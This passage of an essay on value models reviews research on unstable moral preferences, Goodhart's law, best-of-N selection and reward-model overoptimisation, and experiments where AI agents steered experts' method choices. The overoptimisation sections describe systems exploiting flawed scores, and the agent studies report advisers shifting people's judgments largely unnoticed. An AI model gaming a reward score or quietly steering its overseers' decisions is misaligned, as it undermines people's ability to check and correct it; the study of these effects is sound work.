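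This worry is plausible because people often construct their preferences as they answer. The match can also arise when a patient who has already decided on surgery adjusts his ratings to justify it.

Multi-criteria decision analysis led to more matching choices than the other exercises, so Witteman and colleagues suggest that designers consider it. But it also shows patients which treatment fits the ratings they have just given. A trial that uses the same ratings to judge the match therefore partly measures whether patients followed the calculation, and an official who always buys the top-scoring buses would do very well on such a test.

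Regret is a more independent measure, because people report it later, when they have lived with the decision. In the Cochrane review, 22 trials measured regret and found no clear difference between decision aids and usual care. This doesn't support the idea that the aids brought people closer to what they really wanted, though the better matches may still have been real, since most patients may have been content either way.

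### The same kidney case, up to twenty times

To tell whether a model changed a person's values, we need to know how much her answers change without it. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in ten sessions of 60 pairs each over two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides swapped and their details reordered. The results cover the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half the questions.

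In three of the repeated pairs, almost everyone preferred the same patient, and people hardly ever changed their answers. The other three were controversial. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant, had waited 5 years and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants, had waited 3 years and was obese. People chose the first patient 53% of the time.

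On the controversial pairs, participants gave their own more common answer between 86% and 88% of the time. The lowest possible figure is 50%, so their answers were less stable than this sounds. Given how much participants varied, two answers picked at random from one person's responses to the same controversial pair would conflict about a fifth of the time. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair.

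Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on the pair above. Their answers were also less consistent when a model of their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. Some of that correlation arises because the researchers fitted the models to answers that included the repeated pairs, but it also makes sense that people would waver on close calls.

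Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. This small gap exaggerates how inconsistent people are, because each single-session model was fitted to at most 60 answers, while the models of different people used all of their sessions. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, single-session models of the same person still agreed on only about 89% of pairs. So more than half of the 20% disagreement would be there even if nobody had changed their mind.

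A surgeon whose model comes from one afternoon of questions should therefore not read much into its exact weights.

### Reasons that a weighted sum leaves out

The questions can also give the model weights that a person would disown. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed two groups of people 15 pairs of kidney patients. One group had to choose a patient from each pair. The other could also flip a coin, and did so in 30% of its answers. (The language models in the kidney audit hardly ever flipped one.) The more popular patient got 83% of the choices in the first group. In the second, that patient got 89% if the coin flips are left out and 77% if they are split equally between the two patients. If coin flips had simply replaced random guesses, the equal split should have reproduced the first group's 83%.

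When people have to choose between two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four, they overwhelmingly pick the one who drinks less. If they can flip a coin instead, most prefer to. A model fitted to the forced choices will contain a penalty for the fourth drink. A participant who saw that penalty might well say that she never meant to decide anyone's life on one drink a week, and she would be right to change the model.

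In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) found other gaps by asking 20 people to explain their choices between kidney patients. Half of the participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. One cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached the five to ten years that patients on dialysis can typically expect to live. Some counted dependants only if the dependants or the patient were young.

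A weighted sum can badly misstate such views. Suppose a person thinks that having any dependants is worth ten extra years of life, and that having more than one adds nothing. Fitting a straight line to those values for patients with zero, one, two and three dependants gives three years for each dependant. The model would then score a patient with three dependants above one with a single dependant by the equivalent of six years, although the person sees no difference between them. She could quickly correct this if somebody showed it to her, but more data of the same kind would not, because the model can fit only straight lines.

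Explaining their reasons also led four of the 20 participants to change their minds about whether something was relevant. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then found himself using them as a sign of quality of life. An analyst who only collects choices would see this as an inconsistency and miss that he had discovered a reason. Six participants were unsure of their decisions, and some wanted more information about the patients. Most liked the idea of weighting the criteria but could not give exact weights.

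### Letting a program choose the next question

Few people will judge hundreds of patients, so researchers often use active learning, in which a program chooses each question based on the answers so far. If someone has already shown a strong preference for younger patients, the program won't ask them to choose between a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old who are otherwise alike. It chooses the pairs expected to most reduce the remaining uncertainty in the weights, and these are often close calls. Unfortunately, people are also most likely to change their answers on close calls.

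In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who gave known weights to several criteria, and compared two adaptive methods with random questions. Both adaptive methods did better while the weights stayed fixed. The researchers then made the simulated people change their minds partway through, for instance by dropping every criterion except the one they had weighted most, so the adaptive methods had chosen their questions to learn about values the person no longer held. With five criteria and a change after ten questions, the better adaptive method regained its lead within about ten more questions. With ten criteria and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, for the rest of the 50-question session.

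Inconsistent answers did less harm if the weights stayed fixed and only the final choice was noisy. If the weights varied between questions, the adaptive methods lost their advantage unless the variation was small. They also lost it when the simulated people used rules the model could not express. The reversals in real kidney choices could come from noisy choices or from shifting weights, so they don't show how well active learning would work for real people.

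Active learning relies on people's early answers still being true at the end, but if a model succeeds in helping people revise their values, some of those answers won't be. A program could ask people which earlier answers they still stand by and drop the others, but it would have to ask more questions.

### Telling learning from drift

A person learns when she changes her values for a reason she accepts, and drifts when something else changes them, such as the order of the questions or seeing the same numbers every day. In both cases she sincerely reports the new weights as her own, so the weights can't show whether she learned or drifted.

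The simplest way to check whether seeing a model of her values changed someone's judgments is to compare her with people who judged the same cases twice without seeing a model. Someone who judges 20 close cases twice may well contradict herself on about four of them for no particular reason. Changes in a consistent direction are better evidence that the model had an effect, but her judgments could also have drifted that way without it.

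One test of learning is whether a person still endorses a change in their values after hearing the best case for their old view, preferably from somebody who holds it. For example, a surgeon who stops giving weight to patients' dependants should hear from a colleague who thinks they matter. If he can answer the colleague's argument, or at least understands it and still disagrees, his new view is based on more than the model's figures.

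Another test is to repeat the cases some weeks later, without the model and with the details in a different order. If a change has disappeared, it was probably a passing effect of the exercise. But the person may have forgotten a good reason for the change, and reminding him of it would show whether that is what happened. A lasting change is less informative than it seems, because a habit picked up from a screen can also last for years.

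Finally, the change should not depend on the order in which people see the cases and arguments. An analyst can test this by showing half of a group the evidence on dependants first and the other half the evidence on waiting times first. If each half ends up giving more weight to whatever it saw first, the order caused the change. This test works better for groups than for one person, who would already know the arguments when seeing them in a different order.

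Researchers have run parts of these tests. Boerstler and colleagues repeated the cases and shuffled their order but showed participants no model, so they measured the background instability, not whether a revision lasts. The researchers who interviewed 20 people asked for their reasons but did not check weeks later whether the four who had changed their minds still held their new views. The coin-flip experiment, which is related to the question-order test, showed that answers depend on which responses people may give. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a plan to predict what people would say if they saw cases in more than one order. None of the kidney studies followed anyone who revised their values because they had seen a model of their own choices.

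The hospital committee could do this itself. After its members learn that they have treated dependants as worth 20 years of age, each could write down a new figure and the reason for it, hear from a colleague who disagrees, and judge a shuffled set of old cases a month later. Some members could see the figure of 20 before they discuss dependants, and the rest only afterwards. If the first group's new figures are much closer to 20 than the second group's, the committee should not yet rewrite its policy around the new figure.

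## How much over-optimisation remains when a person chooses

Even after a committee has revised its weights, picking the highest-scoring of many options tends to favour ones that its model scores too highly. In simple cases, we can calculate how large this effect is and how much a person's judgement reduces it.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can fail when people rely on it. In the regressional version, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise that raises it. In the extremal version, selection leads to options unlike those used to develop the measure, and its old relationship with the goal breaks down. In the causal version, someone acts on a measure that was correlated with the goal, and the action breaks the correlation. The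 adversarial version requires another party who knows the measure and has different aims.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate causal failure with a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, even though enough windmills would slow the wind. A city might similarly notice that places with new buses have more passengers, and buy new buses, although places have both because they are rich. Using the model only to advise an official doesn't correct this error if the official has the same false belief about causes. It helps only if someone who knows better can object before the city signs the contract.

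Adversarial failures are less likely if bidders can't predict the official's choice from the weights, but this protection weakens as he follows the ranking more reliably.

Selection alone is enough to cause regressional and extremal failures, without an opponent or a mistaken intervention, so they are the easiest to quantify.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that people who choose the highest-scoring option should expect to be disappointed, even if each option's score is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its score therefore exceeds its value by at least as much as the truly best option's score exceeds that option's value. The truly best option's score is right on average,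 because errors in the scores don't affect which option is truly best. So the chosen option's score is, on average, too high or at best exactly right.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, all the options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve. The highest-scoring option's score exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. This excess is smaller when the options' true values differ, but the original paper overstated the reduction. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raises the estimated excess from 0.22 to 0.54.

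Usually some options are better than others, so suppose that both the true value v and the model's error e vary from option to option as independent standard normals. An average option is then worth 0, and the score is s = v + e, with a variance of 2. Value and error contribute equally to that variance, so on average half of any score is value:

E(v | s) = s / 2

The highest of five draws from a standard normal is 1.16 on average. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring of five options has an average score of 1.16 × 1.41 = 1.64 and an average value of 0.82.

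| Options searched | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

A council that searches 10,000 plans will overestimate its chosen plan by more than three times as much as a council that searches five, but it will also get a much better plan. This form of the curse is mainly a problem for people who take the score literally, for example by borrowing money based on it.

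Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a prior estimate of the option's value, which here means halving the scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failures the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes"), while Manheim and Garrabrant say that the effect "cannot be avoided". Both are right, because halving every score removes the disappointment but leaves the same option on top. The council with five plans therefore still gets 0.82, rather than the 1.16 it would get if it knew their true values.

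The correction can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose an unfamiliar bus maker's offer scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and a familiar maker's offer scores 2 with an error variance of 0.5. The best estimates of their values are 3/4 = 0.75 and 2/1.5 = 1.33, so the familiar maker's offer is the better choice. An official who distrusts a surprisingly good offer from an unfamiliar company may be making roughly this calculation.

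The choice depends only on the differences between scores, so an error that affects all the options' scores equally does not change it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that the effect of an AI model's errors depends on how they relate to the behaviour that selection favours.

### When searching further stops helping

The winner's true value keeps rising in the table because very large errors are rare under a bell curve. A score of 10 could come from a value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a value of 0 and an error of 10. If value and error are both standard normal, the even split is about 72 billion times as likely.

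Now suppose the error has a heavy tail, meaning extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. If the probability of a large error falls with the cube of its size, an error of 10 is only 8 times rarer than an error of 5. A value of 5, however, is still about 270,000 times rarer than a value of 0. A score of 10 is therefore much more likely to belong to an ordinary option with a very large error.

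Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives options no better than average. If the independent errors are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the selected options can rise indefinitely. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a bleaker result for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than true value has, because higher scores among the top-scoring options then go with lower true value.

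Bell-shaped errors can also cause trouble if they are larger for bad options than for good ones. Suppose that right answers to a question have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.25. Right answers usually win in a small sample, but in a large enough sample the highest score will belong to a wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the number of answers at which the best wrong score catches up:

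n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for right answers, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for wrong ones. In the example, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000, so choosing the best of five would be fairly safe, but choosing the best of 10,000 would not.

It is less clear how often real models have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But their reassuring result also requires the errors to be independent of true value, and they think this is probably not the case.

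In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample makes the result worse. They used public collections of language models' answers to questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions, with 32 answers per question. Larger samples rarely made the result worse, and every such failure was in code generation. This is reassuring for people choosing among 32 options, but it is weak evidence about choosing among 10,000, because an answer that badly fools the scoring model might turn up only once in a thousand.

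### Measuring selection pressure

Selection pressure depends on how many options someone searches and how strongly they favour the top scores. For the best of n options, researchers measure it as:

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let u be an option's rank as a fraction, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Without selection, every u is equally likely. The rank of the best of n options has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected options. The average of ln u over those options is −1/n, so the divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. It is measured in nats, the equivalent of bits for natural logarithms.

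Choosing the best of five options applies 0.81 nats, and choosing the best of 10,000 applies 8.21. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the formula is exact when no two options tie and an upper bound otherwise.

A small n is also a safeguard because the density is never greater than n, so choosing the best of five can make any particular option at most five times as likely as it was before. If the model vastly overrates one option in a million, the council has at most a five in a million chance of ending up with it. Training a system against a model offers no such guarantee. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores have heavy tails, a system can get an arbitrarily high average score with hardly any divergence by very occasionally producing an extremely overrated answer.

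Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true value changes with selection pressure. Human judgements were too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller models on its choices, used these to pick the best of n answers, and checked how the large model rated the winners. With d as the square root of K, the true score followed this curve:

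R(d) = d(α − βd)

The formula, chosen from results with up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the winner has a value of 0.70 with five options, 1.00 with about 147 and 0.81 with 10,000. In this example, the winner from 10,000 options is still better than the winner from five, even though 10,000 is well past the peak.

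Gao and colleagues link α to regressional failures and β mainly to extremal ones. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer length, and a hard enough search will find answers far longer than anyone wants. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reinforcement learning produced a different curve, d(α − β log d), and needed more nats for the same gain, so K is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

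Later work suggests that the curve is not universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that an imperfect model can produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. Gui and colleagues found that declines can be rare in practice.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the highest achievable gain in true value grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the model and K is the selection pressure. Raising K far beyond ln M therefore brings no further benefit and may do harm. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and searched up to 8,192 answers per question, and the formula fitted well even when noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. In the simplest version of the theory, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain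 by only about 40%. But a large reward model again stood in for people, so the experiments can't show what happens when human judgements are wrong or change.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose the council has five plans and a councillor estimates the value of each one herself, with errors as large as the model's but independent of them. If she averages her estimates with the model's scores, the variance of the error falls from 1 to 0.5, and the plan with the highest average is worth 1.16/√1.5 = 0.95. Choosing by her estimates or the model's scores alone would give 0.82, and choosing with perfect knowledge would give 1.16, so averaging closes a little over a third of the gap. It also reduces the disappointment from 0.82 to 0.47.

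If the councillor makes exactly the same errors as the model, averaging changes nothing and the plan is still worth 0.82. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is worth 0.88. Unlike errors shared between the plans, errors she shares with the model don't cancel out, because both overrate the same plans.

Even if her errors are independent of the model's, including her estimates can make the choice worse if her judgement is poor. If her errors have twice the model's standard deviation, a simple average gives 0.78, which is worse than following the model alone. Giving her estimates a quarter of the model's weight gives 0.87, so a fairly bad judge can still help if she knows how large her errors are.

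Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, study a version in which an algorithm ranks a set of items and shows its top few to a person, who picks one. If the person's and the algorithm's rankings are equally accurate and their errors are independent, showing the person two items gives them together a better chance of picking the best item than either would have alone. The advantage disappears, and they do worse together, when the person's own ranking shifts towards the algorithm's order. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) applies a similar model to job applicants, includes a measure of how closely the screening algorithm and the hiring manager agree, and argues for making the two less alike.

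### A shortlist of five from 10,000 plans

The calculation changes if a program generates 10,000 flood plans and shows the councillor the five with the highest scores. Most of the selection has then happened before she chooses, though to her it looks the same as choosing between five plans that engineers drew up. If she picked one of the five at random, the selection pressure would still be about 7.2 nats, compared with 8.2 for always taking the top plan.

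This isn't necessarily bad. With independent, bell-shaped errors, the five plans have an average score of 4.99 and an average value of 2.49, and the top-scoring one is worth 2.72. A councillor with independent judgement can choose a plan worth about 3.0, far more than the 0.95 she could get from five random plans. She gets about 3.0 even if she ignores the scores on the shortlist, because they are so close together (5.45 to 4.69) that they barely help identify the best plan.

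But suppose that ten of the 10,000 plans protect the town by sending the water to a downstream village that the model leaves out, which raises their scores by 10 and lowers their true value by 3. The best of the other plans scores about 5.45, so plans that flood the village will almost certainly take all five places on the shortlist. The top-scoring plan has a true value of about −1.9. Even if the councillor knew every plan's true value, she could expect no more than about −1.5 from the shortlist, which is worse than a plan picked at random from the 10,000.

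Her judgement therefore has little effect if she can only choose from the list. It helps only if she notices the village, rejects all five plans and asks for the model to be repaired.

Five plans drawn at random would have only a 0.5% chance of including any of the ten, so a small set of options protects against extremal failures if it is drawn at random. A shortlist removes that protection but looks no different to the person who receives it.

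### Making the choice count

The council can reduce the pressure by having the program draw 100 of the 10,000 plans at random and shortlist the best five of those. There is then about a 90% chance that none of the 100 floods the village. If one does, it will probably be on the shortlist next to four sound plans, and the contrast may help the councillor notice what is wrong with it. However, when the model has no such flaw, her choice is worth about 2.0 instead of 3.0. Whether the smaller draw is better overall depends on how likely the council thinks a serious flaw is, and how bad it would be.

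Testing the model on a small number of plans can't answer that question. Gui and colleagues show that the result of choosing the best of N depends almost entirely on roughly the top 1/N of the scores. A test with 100 plans would miss all ten bad plans about 90% of the time, however carefully the engineers checked the results. The engineers would have to examine the winners from a search as large as the one they intend to use.

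The councillor should also form her own estimate without relying on the model's scores. She could write it down before seeing any scores, and the program could present the shortlist in random order. Hiding the scores would lose almost no useful information, since they add so little once the list is drawn up. These steps don't guarantee that her errors will be independent of the model's, because she may have learned to judge plans from the same reports that the engineers used to build it. Experiments would have to test whether people's errors are independent.

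A city buying buses can face over-optimisation even if it has perhaps five offers and no program generating more. If each company has tried 2,000 combinations of price, reliability and delivery time against the published weights and submitted the one with the highest score, the official is choosing among five offers selected from 10,000.

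## Whether the person still judges independently of the model

A councillor's own estimates can correct a model when her errors differ from the model's, but not if she changes her estimates to match its scores as soon as she sees them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment on how often professionals defer to advice in this way. The researchers varied the advice at random, which makes the experiment close to an ideal test of advisory use, because it shows what people would have decided if the advice had been different.

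### Fifty analysts and a fictional farming cooperative

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 analysts data on a fictional farming cooperative and asked whether it should expand or end its advisory programme for farms. The analysts all had experience in causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to establish what causes what, and worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

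*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices of method that each analyst had to make. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms in the programme with other farms after adjusting for differences between them, or compare how much the two groups had changed over time. They could estimate the effect on the enrolled farms or on the cooperative's whole membership. And they could count every farm equally or weight each by its production.

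A competent analyst could defend either option in each choice. For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option without misrepresenting the data, and it had to back down if the evidence went against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the figure for each choice: 92% for how to measure productivity, 90% for how to count the farms, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for which farms to cover.

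An analyst who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time, so the 86% match rate does not directly measure the agent's influence. Herdagdelen and colleagues also report that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined 72% of these decisions, and in the other 28% the analyst would have made the same choice either way. If a few people did defy it, the coin determined more than 72%.

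Analysts who had already expressed a preference before the agent made its case switched in 60% of cases where it disagreed with them and 6% where it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report.

### What settled the recommendation

A coin flip also decided which side the agent took on whether to expand the programme, but this seemed to matter much less. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending the programme. With about 25 analysts on each side, the gap is four or five people. The main analysis estimated the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, notes that this comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value,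 so it is unclear whether the agent's advice on the final question had any effect of its own.

The agent may still have influenced the final recommendations indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the sides the agent had taken on the four choices of method predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. By the time the analysts reached the final question, they had a numerical estimate, and the agent had already influenced how they calculated it.

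Suppose the programme raises productivity by 6% on small farms and by 1% on large ones, and that small farms make up 90% of the members but grow only 30% of the crop. The average gain is 5.5% if every farm counts equally and 2.5% if farms are weighted by production. Obozrevatel reports that the analysts were working to a threshold of 3–4%, so the first figure favours expanding the programme and the second favours ending it. An analyst who let the agent decide how to count the farms could then ignore its advice on what to recommend, rely on the figures, and still reach a conclusion that depended on the agent's earlier choice.

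How to count the farms is also a question about values, because it depends on whether the cooperative exists for its farmers or for its harvest. A council faces a similar choice when its engineers count flooded homes instead of residents. If the councillors argue only about the final ranking, they may be using their independent judgement where it has the least effect.

### How the analysts explained their choices

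The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But according to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as those who gave it the leading role. When they had to justify their choices, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

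The 15% is not evidence of dishonesty. People asked for their reasons usually don't say who suggested them, and an experienced analyst may have known some of the arguments already. But a manager would learn very little from these justifications about whether her analysts were thinking for themselves. Their confidence wouldn't help her either, since Mediafax reports that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident as the rest.

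People also missed this kind of influence long before they had AI agents. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the asking price influenced their valuations as strongly as it did those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

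### Giving way to a good argument

TecnoAndroid objects that following a persuasive and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's autonomy. I think this is right about each individual analyst. Someone with no strong view who hears a sound case for measuring yield per hectare and then adopts that measure isn't being foolish, since she has other things to do than spend an afternoon looking for the best case against it.

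But the agent would have made an equally sound case for yield per unit of cost, and in at least 72% of the decisions the analyst would have accepted the opposite advice. Being persuaded is evidence for an option only if the case for the alternative would have been less persuasive. Here it usually would not have been, so an analyst's agreement depended more on the coin toss than on the farms or anything she cared about. If her employer was relying on her to check the agent's judgement, the check failed, however reasonable she was.

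Together, her choices largely determined whether the cooperative would keep its programme, though it may hardly have mattered which of two defensible options she picked in any single case.

Also, no coin toss decides the recommendation in ordinary use, so an AI model that prefers one method will tend to recommend it to everyone. Mediafax reports that the researchers worry that separate teams could reach similar conclusions because they share a model's preferences. If ten teams consult the same agent and each has an 86% chance of following its recommendation, on average between eight and nine of them will choose the same method, which a reader would probably take as a strong consensus. If each team had tossed its own coin instead, eight or more would have chosen the same method only about 11% of the time.

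### Why a table may have less influence

The agent in this experiment argued, wrote code and could answer objections, whereas a formal value model such as a weighted sum only gives one bus offer 0.70 and the other 0.65. The evidence about value models is therefore indirect, and there are reasons to expect a table of scores to influence people less. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarises some earlier research which found that an interactive writing assistant changed people's attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text.

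The experiment may also overstate the influence of ordinary agents. The researchers made the agent's preferences strong to measure their effect, and they tested one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The cooperative was fictional, so nobody had to live with the result. Anthropic also makes the agent, so an independent team should repeat the experiment.

Still, software can impair expert judgement even when it presents no arguments. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers who examined cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. This is a small group, but their independent judgement was the most valuable to preserve.

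A person might find it especially hard to reject a model fitted to her own choices, because she would have to reject choices she made herself. If she is only now working out how much a dry home is worth to her, she also has no earlier view to defend. This is still a guess, because nobody has yet run the coin-flip experiment with a table of weights.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

A model can influence a person's values without recommending anything. Rahman and colleagues gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas. For each, participants wrote advice to the person who had asked for it and filled in a standard questionnaire on how much different values mattered to them. For the second dilemma, the researchers randomly assigned participants either to talk to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or to read a fixed text based on the same three models' output. The researchers named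 no values in their instructions to the chatbots and told them not to advocate any, recommend an action or settle the dilemma.

People who had talked to a chatbot moved towards "personal focus" compared with those who only read the text. They gave relatively more weight to things like their own success and freedom, and relatively less to tradition, security and the welfare of others. Most of the movement was towards self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. The shift towards personal focus was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user ended up with more personal focus than about 64% to 69% of those who read the text.

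All three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had shrunk to almost nothing.

The shift's short duration eases the fear that a conversation will permanently change someone's character. But a person who asks a chatbot about a job offer and replies to the employer ten minutes later decides while the shift is still present. Someone who consulted a chatbot before every important decision might make each one while affected, though the study didn't test this.

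The study also provides weaker evidence about people's decisions than about their questionnaire answers. Participants' advice contained words and ideas from their conversations, but the researchers found no sign that the advice had become more similar across participants. Participants' opinions of the chatbots didn't predict who had shifted, so asking people whether they trust or like an adviser is a poor way to tell whether it has influenced them.

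When a chatbot does try to persuade, the effect can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift participants' moral judgements changed those judgements for two weeks. Chats with a neutral chatbot had no such effect, and participants found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing.

### When overruling a model makes things worse

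People sometimes do better to defer to a model than to rely on their own judgment. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as who would do well in training or break parole. The formulas did at least as well in all but one. Meehl allowed that a person sometimes knows something decisive that the formula leaves out. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But people who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to see such exceptions where there are none.

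*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI alone was more accurate than the person, and to increase it when the person alone was more accurate. So a city that adds a human decision-maker to an accurate forecasting model may well get worse forecasts.

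Anthropic's experiment provides weak evidence of the same thing. Another 11 analysts chose to work without the agent, and six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used it. Those 11 also took longer, a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. But they had less experience on average and had chosen their own group, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to the agent.

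In other experiments, people accepted advice they should have rejected. TecnoAndroid describes research from July 2026 by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants in five experiments. Participants answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions, they admitted ignorance far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

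These findings are compatible, because people who are poor at telling good advice from bad can overrule the good and accept the bad. The questions in these studies had known answers, so researchers could count the mistakes.

It is unclear what would make an override mistaken on a question of values. Formulas beat experts partly because outcome data determine how much weight each piece of evidence gets, and partly because formulas are consistent. A model of a surgeon's values has only the advantage of consistency. Consistency is still useful, as it was in the models of the clinicians, and some of the surgeon's overrides will result only from tiredness. But people waver mostly on close calls, where the choice matters little by their own values.

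Cases that justify overriding the model, like Meehl's broken leg, are probably also much more common with value models than with his formulas. Business students failed to think of about half of the objectives they later recognised as their own, so a model built from their lists would have left out that half. When such a model ranks an internship first and the student feels reluctant, a missing objective is a very ordinary explanation.

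The evidence on overrides therefore applies only to some parts of a decision. An official buying buses should hesitate to replace a tested forecast of breakdowns with a hunch, because the hunch will probably be worse and the repair records will eventually show it. He has much more reason to overrule the model's €750,000 value for avoiding a breakdown. He can't tell from a single score which of the two he disagrees with, so he should ask for the forecasts and the weights separately.

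### Judging before seeing the score

The most natural safeguard is to have people form a view before they see the model's. Mediafax says the researchers proposed this, among other measures. The 60% figure suggests that it isn't enough, because those analysts already had a view when the agent disagreed with them, and they usually gave it up.

Having a view seems to have helped a little. Analysts with a stated preference ended up with the agent's option in 60% of the cases where it disagreed with them and 94% of those where it agreed. The coin made agreement and disagreement about equally likely, so overall they took the agent's option about 77% of the time. The figure for all decisions was 86%, so analysts without a stated preference must have taken the agent's option more than 86% of the time. However, the researchers didn't randomly choose who stated a preference, and the people who did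 may have known more.

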